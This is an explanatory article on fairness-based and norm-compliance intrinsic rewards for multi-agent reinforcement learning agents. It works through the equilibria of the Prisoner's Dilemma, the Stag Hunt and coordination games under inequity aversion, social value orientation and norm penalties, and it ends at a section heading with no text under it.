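# Fairness rewards and norm-compliance rewards in artificial agents: inequity aversion, social value orientation and learned norms

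## Two ways to reward an agent for how it treats others

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, each from its own reward. When agents can gain at one another's expense, each may learn to do so, and the group then earns less than it could have.

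A designer who wants such agents to cooperate can add a term to each agent's reward without changing the environment. One kind of term depends on how payoffs are distributed across the group. For instance, an agent may lose reward for earning more than its co-players (the other agents or people in the same interaction), or for earning less. Another kind depends on whether the agent behaves in ways its group approves of. Both ideas began as explanations of why people cooperate, and both can make an artificial agent refrain from exploiting others.

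### A dilemma in four numbers

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives player A's payoff first and player B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
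| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. If both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices where no player can gain by switching alone. A player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it can still be bad for everyone.

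In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) call the two motives for defecting in this game greed and fear. Greed is the temptation to exploit a cooperator, because defecting against one yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. Fear is the wish to avoid being exploited, because defecting against a defector yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Some dilemmas contain only one of these motives. In the Stag Hunt, exploiting a cooperator yields less than cooperating with one, so fear is the only motive, and a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect. A reward term designed to remove greed may therefore leave fear in place.

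### From a single move to a learned policy

In the table, cooperation is a single move, but sharing a fishery or maintaining an irrigation canal takes many actions over months, and no single one of them is the cooperative one. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the word to policies, where a policy is an agent's full rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. A reinforcement learning agent begins with a more or less random policy and changes it to increase the total reward it can expect from then on, with distant rewards counting for less. In their simulations, a reward lost 1 percent of its weight with each step of delay, so an apple a hundred steps away counted for a little over a third of an apple now. Such an agent has trouble learning that taking too much now will leave it with too little much later.

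A sequential social dilemma is a social dilemma played out over many steps in a simulated world, where cooperation is a learned policy. To check whether a world qualifies, researchers sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones, run them together, and compare the long-run payoffs. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the conditions for any number of agents $N$. When $\ell$ agents cooperate, $R_c(\ell)$ is the average payoff of the cooperators and $R_d(\ell)$ is that of the defectors.

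- Everyone cooperating must pay each agent more than everyone defecting does: $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$.
- It must also pay more than cooperating among defectors.
- Defectors must out-earn cooperators, $R_d(\ell) > R_c(\ell)$, when few agents cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

Sorting the policies involves some judgment. In one of the 2017 games, two agents gather apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam. The researchers counted a policy as defecting if it fired the beam often, which requires a threshold for "often" and leaves policies in the middle in neither class.

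The table doesn't show that each agent treats the others as part of its environment, and that this environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. Cooperation can fail because defection earns more reward, or because the agents never happen to follow a cooperative policy for long enough to learn from it.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the simulation work uses Hughes and colleagues' versions of two worlds, Cleanup and Harvest. Both are flat grids where five agents move around, each seeing only the area near it. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

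In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard some distance from a river. Waste builds up in the river until it covers 40 percent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and at 40 percent they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that point, so no agent earns anything until one leaves the orchard to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples that grow as a result go to whichever agents are in the orchard, so each agent earns more if another agent cleans.

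In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, and they regrow faster when more are nearby. An empty square with three or more apples within two steps of it grows a new one with probability 0.05 per time step, an average wait of 20 steps. The average wait is 50 steps with two apples nearby and 200 with one. With none, nothing grows, so a patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the world resets.

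An agent alone in the orchard would have good reason to leave a few apples unpicked, because it would collect whatever grew from them. In a group, that reason mostly disappears. Harvest is based on a commons game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). According to the paper, an agent that holds back gets nothing for its restraint and still has fewer apples to pick later when the others overpick.

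In economists' terms, Cleanup is a public goods problem, where agents need to do something that lowers their own reward, and Harvest is a commons problem, where they need to refrain from something that would raise it. A reward term that solves one may do little for the other. In both games, an agent can also punish another by hitting it with a beam, which subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's.

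These worlds are still widely used. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a fast test suite for sequential social dilemmas, includes both, and *OpenSocialJax* (2026) adds randomly generated versions with hidden rules. The details vary, so scores from different versions are not comparable, even when the worlds share a name. In the Cleanup of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), an agent loses 1 point of reward each time it uses the cleaning beam, while in the 2018 version it lost only the time it could have spent picking. In *Gossip Agents* (2026), the Harvest beam removes its target from play for a while and imposes no fine.

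### Rewards from outside and inside

Apples and fines are extrinsic rewards, which come from the environment. An intrinsic reward is one that the designer adds inside the agent. The agent learns from the sum of the two and cannot treat them differently. Researchers, however, normally score a group by its extrinsic reward alone, so an intrinsic term counts as a success only if it leads to more apples or fewer fines, however much intrinsic reward the agents collect.

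An outcome-based reward is an intrinsic reward that the designer computes from how payoffs are divided between the agent and others. The best-known kind is inequity aversion, from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which subtracts a penalty when an agent earns less than others (disadvantageous inequity) or more than others (advantageous inequity). Hughes and colleagues compare the two penalties to envy and guilt but call these reductionist models of the emotions, which seems right, since the "guilt" is a subtraction. Another kind is social value orientation (SVO), a term from psychology. Here the designer gives the agent a target ratio of others' reward to its own, written as an angle. An agent at 0° is selfish, one at 45° aims for equal shares, and one at 90° is altruistic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation (3 each) and mutual defection (1 each) are both at 45°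 because both give equal payoffs.

The other family, norm-compliance rewards, gives an agent reward for following its group's norm or for sanctioning others as that norm requires.

### Norms, sanctions and conventions

A norm is a group's shared classification of behavior as approved or disapproved, usually backed by sanctions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can pick up unfamiliar norms, distinguishes norms from physical barriers such as walls, which make actions impossible, and from tasks, which make some actions useless. An agent can still take an action that a norm forbids, and may well benefit from it, but the group reacts. The paper's example is a new employee at a care home, who must work out where to walk without disturbing residents and when it is acceptable to change the television channel. These rules are unwritten, so the employee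 learns them by watching others and noticing who gets reprimanded.

A sanction is an act that signals disapproval and makes its target worse off. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, use the car horn as an example. The noise itself is unpleasant, but a honk hurts mostly because its target knows what it means. Drivers also honk to warn, so a honk is not always a sanction. In simulated worlds, an agent may likewise fire a beam at a rival because the rival broke a rule, or just to get at its apples. This ambiguity is worse in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only way to punish a defector is to defect. An onlooker who sees a defection cannot tell from the move alone whether it was the offense or the punishment.

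The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that some norms carry no sanctions and that people often comply when nobody could catch them. The article discusses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a person follows a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. Most of the artificial agents have a more limited version of this, because any expectations they form come from the sanctions they learn from.

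A convention is one of several stable ways to coordinate, each worth following if others follow it. Driving on the right is a convention, and so is greeting people with a handshake rather than a bow. This analysis goes back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view. Self-interest is enough to sustain an established convention, because nobody gains by being the only one to drive on the left. It is usually not enough to sustain a norm of cooperation. In Harvest, for example, an agent can gain by overpicking when everyone else holds back.

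Norms and conventions still overlap. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines normative behavior as behavior that a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages, where the convention holds widely among strangers. On this view, the arbitrary part is what the group punishes. A Harvest group could fine anyone who takes the last apples in a patch, or it could close half the orchard at a time and fine trespassers. Either rule might keep the apples growing if most agents enforce it. Payoffs alone often do not determine which of several stable outcomes a group settles on, a problem called equilibrium selection.

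### The same restraint for different reasons

Two hypothetical agents belong to a Harvest group that fines anyone who picks from a patch with only two apples left. The first agent has an intrinsic penalty for earning more than others. Overpicking puts it ahead and increases the penalty, so it learns to slow down. The second has an intrinsic penalty for doing what its group disapproves of. It learns which picking draws fines and stops picking that way. An observer who only counted the apples each agent picked might not be able to tell the two apart.

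Now suppose the group changes its rule. Agents may use any patch, but the east half of the orchard is off limits early in the episode and the west half later on. Apples still give a reward of 1 and regrow as before, and every agent can earn as much as it did under the old rule. The second agent's intrinsic penalty now applies to different acts. The first agent's penalty still depends only on earnings. So long as it is not ahead of the others, that penalty is zero on either side of the orchard and gives it no reason to respect the new boundary. It may still learn to do so because a fine of 50 reduces its extrinsic reward, but then it is learning from the fines, and the fairness term contributes nothing.

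The agents also behave differently if the payoffs change but the rule does not. Suppose one agent starts to earn 2 for every apple. The fairness penalty gives it a reason to pick less because it is now ahead of the others, but the norm penalty does not, since it still isn't breaking any rule.

Each kind of reward has an obvious way to fail. A penalty on inequality does not discourage agents from stripping the orchard if they all do it at the same speed, because none ends up with more than the others. If the group approves of stripping the orchard, a norm-compliance reward gives an agent an added reason to join in.

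The two rewards also need different information. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see a running record of every other agent's rewards, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but much harder outside one. Vinitsky and colleagues observe that a company may want to keep its agents' rewards private and that people cannot broadcast theirs, whereas anyone nearby can hear a sanction such as a car horn. Their agent learns to predict what the group will sanction and receives an intrinsic reward for sanctioning in line with that prediction. It receives no direct reward for complying, so when it complies, it does so because the other agents' sanctions reduce its reward.

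A designer can use both kinds of reward in one agent, but which to rely on depends on two questions. The first is which reward produces cooperation in a social dilemma, and whether the answer is the same when cooperation means cleaning a river as when it means leaving apples on a tree. The second is which reward lets an agent adapt when expectations change, either because its group has adopted a new rule or because the agent, like the new employee at the care home, has joined a group whose rules it has never seen.

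## Theory: how each reward changes a social dilemma

An intrinsic reward changes the game an agent learns to play. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) explains this with an idea from social psychology. The "given matrix" of a game lists the payoffs set by its rules. The "effective matrix" lists what each outcome is worth to a player who also has preferences about how others fare. Writing out the effective matrix and finding its equilibria shows how a reward term changes a social dilemma.

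In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. A reward term that outweighs the gain of 2 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection also remains one unless the term outweighs the gain of 1 as well. Some kinds of reward term can't outweigh both gains, however large the designer makes them.

### Inequity aversion

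Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 formula, which Hughes and colleagues build on, subtracts two penalties from an agent's payoff:

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

Here $U_i$ is the total that agent $i$ tries to maximize and $r_i$ is its extrinsic payoff. $B_i$ measures how far the agent is behind its co-players and $A_i$ how far it is ahead of them, each averaged over the $N - 1$ others:

$$B_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(0,\,r_j - r_i), \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(0,\,r_i - r_j)$$

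Only co-players who earn more than the agent add to $B_i$, and only those who earn less add to $A_i$. The weight $\alpha_i$ (envy) sets how much being behind reduces the agent's reward, and $\beta_i$ (guilt) sets how much being ahead reduces it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the players' payoffs differ only when one cooperates and the other defects, and then they differ by 5. The agent's effective payoffs are:

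| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | −5α |
| **Agent defects** | 5 − 5β | 1 |

Against a cooperator, the agent does at least as well by cooperating when 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, or β ≥ 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating yields −5α, which is never above zero, and defecting yields 1, so mutual defection is an equilibrium for any values of α and β. Enough guilt (a high enough β) therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. The agent no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator (greed), but it still does better by defecting if it expects the other player to defect (fear).

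Which equilibrium a pair reaches depends on what each expects. If the agent thinks its co-player will cooperate with probability $q$, and β is above 0.4, it should cooperate when

$$q \geq \frac{1 + 5\alpha}{5\alpha + 5\beta - 1}$$

If an agent has a guilt weight of β = 0.6 and no envy (α = 0), a 50 percent chance that the other agent will cooperate is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. If α is 1 instead, the chance must be about 86 percent, because an envious agent loses more when the other defects. Fehr and Schmidt thought most people feel envy more strongly than guilt, though Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

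The 0.4 threshold doesn't carry over to Cleanup or Harvest. Hughes and colleagues' agents compare time-smoothed rewards at every step, and their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

### Social value orientation

McKee and colleagues first turn the distribution of rewards into an angle:

$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

where $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other players. The agent then maximizes

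$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta_i\right|$$

where $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ is its target angle and $w$ is the weight on missing it. The thresholds below use radians, in which 45° is π/4, or about 0.785. In degrees every weight would be 57 times smaller.

If the target is 45°, each of the two unequal outcomes misses it by 45°, or 0.785 radians. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 5 − 0.785w, so the agent cooperates once w reaches 8/π, about 2.55. Against a defector, cooperating yields −0.785w and defecting yields 1, so the agent always defects. In this game, a 45° agent is equivalent to an inequity-averse agent with equal envy and guilt weights.

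This equality matters at the start of training, when agents act more or less at random. Suppose the co-player cooperates half the time. If the agent cooperates, it falls behind half the time, and if it defects, it gets ahead half the time. The expected penalties cancel out, leaving only the extrinsic payoff, which averages 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. No value of w makes a 45° agent prefer to cooperate with such a co-player. An inequity-averse agent would prefer to cooperate if its guilt exceeded its envy by at least 0.6, which is the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt expected of most people.

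With a target of 90°, exploiting a cooperator is 90° off, equal outcomes are 45° off, and being exploited is on target. The agent cooperates with a defector once w reaches 4/π, about 1.27, and with a cooperator once w reaches 2.55. Above 2.55, cooperation is dominant (better whatever the co-player does), and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Between 1.27 and 2.55, the agent does the opposite of its co-player, and two such agents have stable outcomes in which one exploits the other.

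For any target between 45° and 90°, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator stays at 2.55. Cooperating with a defector requires a target above 67.5°, which is equally far from the angles for being exploited (90°) and mutual defection (45°).

A 90° agent differs slightly from an ordinary altruist. The angle measures the ratio between the players' earnings and ignores their size, so the agent's own earnings count against it even when they take nothing from anyone else. Above a weight of about 3.82, the agent prefers being exploited to mutual cooperation, although mutual cooperation gives the pair 6 in total and exploitation gives them 5.

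### A cost for breaking the norm

The simplest norm-dependent utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \varphi_i\, n(a_i)$$

where $n(a_i)$ is the inappropriateness of the agent's act, from 0 (fully approved) to 1 (fully disapproved), and $\varphi_i$ is the agent's sensitivity to the norm. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, use a close relative that adds sensitivity times appropriateness and rates whole outcomes instead of acts.

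Suppose the group disapproves of every defection, so that defection has $n = 1$ and cooperation has $n = 0$. The penalty φ then reduces the payoff from defecting to 5 − φ against a cooperator and 1 − φ against a defector, and cooperation is dominant once φ exceeds 2. If the group instead disapproves only of defecting against a cooperator, defecting against a defector still yields 1 and cooperating with one still yields 0, so mutual defection is an equilibrium at any φ. Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium once φ reaches 2.

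The best-known formal models have this conditional form. *Aversion to norm-breaking* (López-Pérez, 2008) models a "principled" player who, after breaking the norm, loses γ times the number of players who complied. López-Pérez interprets this loss as shame, which is worse when everyone else behaved well. Under his norm, players should aim for the outcome with the largest total payoff, after a deduction for the gap between the richest and the poorest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that outcome is mutual cooperation. A player therefore loses γ for defecting on a cooperator and nothing for defecting on a defector, which gives the same two equilibria as before, with a threshold of γ = 2.

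His players may also be unsure whether they are facing a principled person or a selfish one. If a share μ of the population is principled and everyone else defects, a principled player is willing to cooperate only when

$$\gamma \geq 1 + \frac{1}{\mu}$$

The required sensitivity is 2 if everyone is principled, 3 if half are, and 5 if a quarter are. These values apply when principled players expect one another to comply. López-Pérez shows that in a different dilemma, where two firms choose how much to produce, mutual distrust can prevent compliance even when each firm knows that the other is principled.

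Bicchieri's 2006 model ties the cost to the harm done. As Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, write it,

$$U_i(s) = \pi_i(s) - k_i \max_{s_{-j} \in L_{-j}}\ \max_{m \neq j}\left\{\pi_m(N_j(s_{-j}),\, s_{-j}) - \pi_m(s),\ 0\right\}$$

Here $s$ is the combination of everyone's choices, $\pi_i(s)$ is player $i$'s material payoff, and $k_i$ is that player's sensitivity. Player $j$ breaks the norm, $N_j(s_{-j})$ is what the norm requires of $j$ given what the others do, and $L_{-j}$ is the set of situations in which the norm requires anything. The double maximum is the largest loss that the violation causes to any other player $m$.

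Suppose the norm is "cooperate with a cooperator," with no rule for how to treat a defector. Defecting on a cooperator reduces the victim's payoff by 3, so the defector's utility is 5 − 3k, and cooperating is at least as good once k reaches 2/3. The formula also subtracts 3k from the victim's utility, because the penalty applies no matter who breaks the norm. Mutual defection doesn't violate the norm and remains an equilibrium.

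In her chapter *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri describes the general result that a social norm turns a game of conflicting interests into a coordination game, provided that each person expects enough others to follow it. Otherwise, people go back to playing the original game. The chapter also gives an example of people avoiding a norm without breaking it. In the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account, the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would then have to reciprocate. An artificial agent penalized for breaking a norm could presumably learn to avoid the norm in the same way, because it receives no penalty when the norm does not apply.

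### Conditional and unconditional rewards

| Reward | Cooperates with a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector | Is mutual defection an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | β ≥ 0.4 | never | always |
| SVO at 45° | w ≥ 2.55 | never | always |
| SVO at 90° | w ≥ 2.55 | w ≥ 1.27 | not above w = 1.27 |
| Norm cost for any defection | φ ≥ 2 | φ ≥ 1 | not above φ = 1 |
| Norm cost for defecting on a cooperator | φ ≥ 2 | never | always |
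| Bicchieri's harm-based cost | k ≥ 0.67 | never | always |

Some fairness rewards and some norm-compliance rewards remove mutual defection, while others of each kind leave it in place. Whether the reward depends on the co-player's behavior matters as much as whether it concerns fairness or norms. An agent with no envy and a guilt of β has the same effective payoffs as an agent with a conditional norm penalty of φ = 5β.

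Unconditional rewards are risky outside a group that shares them, although they look better in the table. Against a selfish stranger, a 90° agent with a large weight cooperates every time, earning 0 while the stranger earns 5. An agent with a conditional reward can defect instead, and then both earn 1. However, a group of conditional cooperators can get stuck earning 1 each instead of 3 because nobody expects anyone else to cooperate.

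### What beliefs can and cannot do

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) studies how far beliefs about a co-player's altruism can sustain cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player maximizes its own payoff plus $a$ times the other's, where $a$ measures its altruism. This is a simpler outcome-based preference than an SVO. Players know their own altruism but have only a belief about the other's, which may be wrong.

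He proves that such a player cooperates when its altruism is at least

$$a^{\text{cut}}(q) = \frac{(P - S) + qK}{(T - P) - qK}, \qquad K = (T - R) - (P - S)$$

where $R$ is the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting on a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. As before, $q$ is the probability that the co-player cooperates. $K$ is greed minus fear, which in the running game is 2 − 1 = 1. The cutoff is then (1 + q)/(4 − q), which rises from 0.25 against a certain defector to 0.67 against a certain cooperator.

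A direct calculation gives the same values at both ends. Cooperating with a defector lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4, so it becomes worthwhile at an altruism of 1/4. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the player's payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3, so it requires an altruism of 2/3. Hashidate also derives a cutoff for guilt, (T − R)/(T − S), which equals 0.4, as above.

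His main result is that when greed is larger than fear, a player who expects more cooperation needs more altruism to cooperate, and there is only one symmetric equilibrium. If altruism in the running game is spread evenly between the two cutoffs, the formula implies that about 54 percent of players cooperate.

When fear is larger than greed, expecting others to cooperate lowers the altruism cutoff for cooperating, so optimistic beliefs can be self-fulfilling. With payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting and −2 for being exploited, and altruism spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting are both equilibria, even though the players' altruism and their information about one another are the same in each. The defecting equilibrium is unstable, however. If players expect a small share $q$ to cooperate, a larger share, $3q/(2 +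 q)$, will want to, and cooperation spreads.

Hashidate finds that inequity aversion also allows several equilibria and illustrates this with a game in which fear is larger than greed. In the running game, greed is larger than fear, but a pair with enough guilt still has two equilibria, so fear does not have to be larger.

The paper's argument about robustness is less convincing. Hashidate supposes that players distrust their own beliefs and guard against error by shifting probability toward less altruistic co-players. A parameter θ measures their confidence, and the shift is larger when θ is lower. In his example, mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection 1, exploiting 10 and being exploited 0. A player initially puts the chance that the other's altruism exceeds a benchmark of 0.43 at 64 percent. At θ = 5, this estimate falls to 36 percent. It is below one half whenever θ is below about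 10.3, and he concludes that cooperation breaks down at that point.

But greed is larger than fear in that example. His own cutoff formula implies that a player who expects less cooperation needs less altruism to cooperate, so doubt about the other player should make her more willing to cooperate. The same happens in the running game. A player with altruism of 0.5 defects if she is sure the other will cooperate (5 for defecting against 4.5 for cooperating) and cooperates if she is sure the other will defect (2.5 for cooperating against 1.5 for defecting).

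The conclusion does hold for inequity-averse agents. An agent with β = 0.6 and no envy stops cooperating if doubt lowers its estimate of the chance that its co-player will cooperate from 60 to 40 percent. The conclusion also holds for altruists when fear is the larger motive.

One of the paper's propositions for players who know each other's altruism cannot be right as stated. In the running game, it implies that a player is certain to cooperate whenever the *other* player's altruism is at least 2/3. But a selfish player facing such an altruist would defect, because defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. The corresponding result for inequity aversion implies that cooperation is certain at a guilt of 0.3, where defection is still dominant. The cutoff formulas do not depend on either result.

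### Can a norm function fit anything?

Economists have long complained that norm-dependent utility allows too many "modeler degrees of freedom," as Kimbrough and Vostroknutov put it. A theorist can explain cooperation by saying that the norm favors it, defection by saying that the norm permits it, and a switch from one day to the next by saying that a different norm applied on each day. If the theorist can freely choose $n$ for every act in every situation, no behavior could count against the theory.

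Inequity aversion is much easier to refute because it makes specific predictions. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator falls from 5 to 4, the guilt threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.25, so the theory predicts that anyone who cooperated before, expecting the other to do the same, will still cooperate. Some of its predictions are wrong. López-Pérez cites an experiment in which half of the participants accepted 375 pesetas instead of 400 so that someone else would get 750 instead of 400, a choice that neither envy nor guilt can explain.

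One reply to the complaint is to measure norms separately, by asking people how appropriate each act is before predicting what they will do. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov point out that this still lets norms vary arbitrarily from one group or setting to the next. They instead derive the norm from the payoffs. For each outcome, they add up how much more each player could have received in every other possible outcome, and call this total "dissatisfaction". They then score appropriateness from −1 for the outcome with the most dissatisfaction to 1 for the outcome with the least.

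For the running game, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's method gives a dissatisfaction of 4 for mutual cooperation, 9 for each unequal outcome and 12 for mutual defection. The corresponding appropriateness scores are 1, −0.25 and −1, and cooperation becomes dominant once the sensitivity φ exceeds 1.6. Neither this theory nor López-Pérez's leaves the modeller free to pick a norm, and both prescribe cooperation in this game. But under López-Pérez's fixed norm, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so a group can still get stuck there. The difference again comes from conditionality, because cooperating with a defector improves the appropriateness score in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's theory but brings no reward in López-Pérez's.

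Deriving norms from payoffs also has a drawback. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov need extra weights to account for ownership, status and group membership, and a theorist could adjust each weight to fit the data. They accept this and require theorists to estimate the weights from separate evidence. In one case, they used a simple allocation task to estimate that people count an outsider's dissatisfaction half as much as an insider's. Predictions based on that figure had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the changes in behavior across 23 other games.

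A norm that depends only on payoffs also cannot represent a rule that chooses between options with equal payoffs. If closing the east half of an orchard leads to the same harvests as closing the west half, the method gives both closures the same score, even though a group may fine people for entering the east half but not the west. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov say they do not mean to explain all norms.

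The complaint is about explaining behavior, but someone who builds an agent chooses $n$ and knows what it rewards. Their practical difficulty is that they have to specify how appropriate each act is in every situation the agent may meet, or have the agent learn this from the group.

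## Theory: choosing among several workable conventions

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one way to cooperate, but many other situations have several, and a group does well only if its members pick the same one. Discouraging defection is not enough in these situations, because agents who all want to cooperate can still fail by cooperating in different ways. A preference about how payoffs are distributed often does nothing to prevent this failure.

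### Two coordination games

The simplest example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. *Convention for One Thought* applies Lewis's basic game to this choice. In that game, two players each get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

| | B drives on the left | B drives on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives on the left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A drives on the right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

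Both conventions are equilibria. The two drivers earn the same amount in every cell, so the inequity term is always zero. An inequity-averse driver therefore faces the same game as a selfish one, however large α and β are. Altruism doesn't help a driver choose between the conventions either, because both are equally good for the other driver.

In other games, the players disagree about which convention is better. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) discusses one called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky.

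| | B picks Bach | B picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose both players are inequity-averse, with an envy weight α of 0.5 and a guilt weight β of 0.25. The players' payoffs differ by 1 at either concert, so a player's favorite concert is worth 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 and the other is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The gap between the two concerts grows from 1 to 1.25. In general it is 1 + α − β, so inequity aversion widens the disagreement whenever envy is stronger than guilt, as Fehr and Schmidt thought it was for most people. It also makes the players more stubborn. A selfish player should give way if the other is at least 60 percent likely to insist, but with these penalties the threshold rises to about 65 percent.

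If α is above 2 for both players, each would rather earn 0 than go along to the other's favorite concert. Each then does better by insisting on their own favorite, whatever the other does, so neither convention is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is the mismatch in which A goes to hear Bach, B goes to hear Stravinsky, and both earn 0. If only one player has an α above 2, that player insists, the other gives way, and the envious player earns 3. A large envy weight therefore helps an agent only against a more accommodating co-player.

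Other outcome-based rewards don't determine which concert the agents choose either. An SVO of 45° penalizes both concerts equally and leaves the gap at 1. An agent that values its co-player's reward as much as its own values each concert at 2.5, which turns the game back into the driving game. If both agents care only about the other's reward, each tries to go to the other's favorite concert, and they can still end up at different ones.

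Fairness is more useful when the players meet repeatedly, because they can take turns. Agents that compare their rewards over time, as Hughes and colleagues' agents do, would have a smaller inequity penalty if they alternated than if they always heard Bach. They would still have to settle on whose favorite comes first.

### When one convention pays more

Preferences about others' payoffs can help when one convention is better for everyone. In a Stag Hunt, two players can hunt a stag together or forage separately. Suppose hunting together gives each player 2, foraging gives 1 whatever the other player does, and hunting alone gives −2. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt, and also for both to forage. A selfish player should hunt only if the other is at least 75 percent likely to hunt, so a little doubt can lead both to forage.

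Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied agents that value their partner's reward as well as their own. An agent that weights the two equally counts the harm to a partner left hunting alone, so foraging is no longer a safe choice for it. In the game above, it should hunt if its partner is at least 37.5 percent likely to hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in any two-player Stag Hunt, making either player more prosocial enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which a pair learns to hunt. Making just one player prosocial enough can ensure that they do. Both players prefer the same equilibrium, so when one begins to hunt more often, the other gains by doing the same. The prosocial agent may therefore earn more for itself in the long run than a selfish one.

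Inequity aversion is less dependable here. Both equilibria pay the players equally, so the penalty applies only when one player hunts alone. Guilt (β) discourages leaving a partner to hunt alone, but envy (α) makes hunting riskier because it lowers the lone hunter's payoff further. In this example, they lower the 75 percent threshold only if α is less than three times β. The threshold falls to 72 percent with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and rises to about 86 percent with α = 1 and β = 0.

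Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations with pairs of learning agents agreed with their theorem, and in the simple game one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. But when five agents each played with all the others, a single prosocial agent made little difference. Making one agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt if that agent was at the center and the other four played only with it. In a "weak-link" game, where each agent's effort lowers its own payoff but the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

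The results also depended on what agents tried early in training. In one grid world, a plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it young but 2 points to both agents if someone picked it ripe. Random movement often led agents to ripe plants, so one prosocial agent was enough to help. In another, a stag chased the nearest agent and injured any agent that met it alone. One prosocial agent helped little there because agents moving at random rarely reached the stag together. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it, even when the penalty for meeting it alone was moderate. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a partner can exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that a selfish agent gets more reward if its partner won't adapt.

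### When learning breaks the tie

Agents can also settle on a convention by learning only from their own experience, with no norm and no concern for others. Suppose each driver expects others to keep right slightly more than half the time. Each driver then does best by keeping right, and every meeting strengthens the expectation. If drivers had initially expected others to keep left slightly more than half the time, they would have settled just as surely on keeping left.

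This works for agents that learn together, but agents with different histories may have learned different conventions. Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents separately with an algorithm called LOLA, in which each agent takes into account how its behavior affects what the other learns. They then matched agents with new partners from other pairs. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the new pairs all cooperated. In a version of Bach or Stravinsky, the original partners had learned to cooperate with each other, but different pairs had settled on different concerts, and many of the new pairs failed to coordinate.

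### A norm as a public signal

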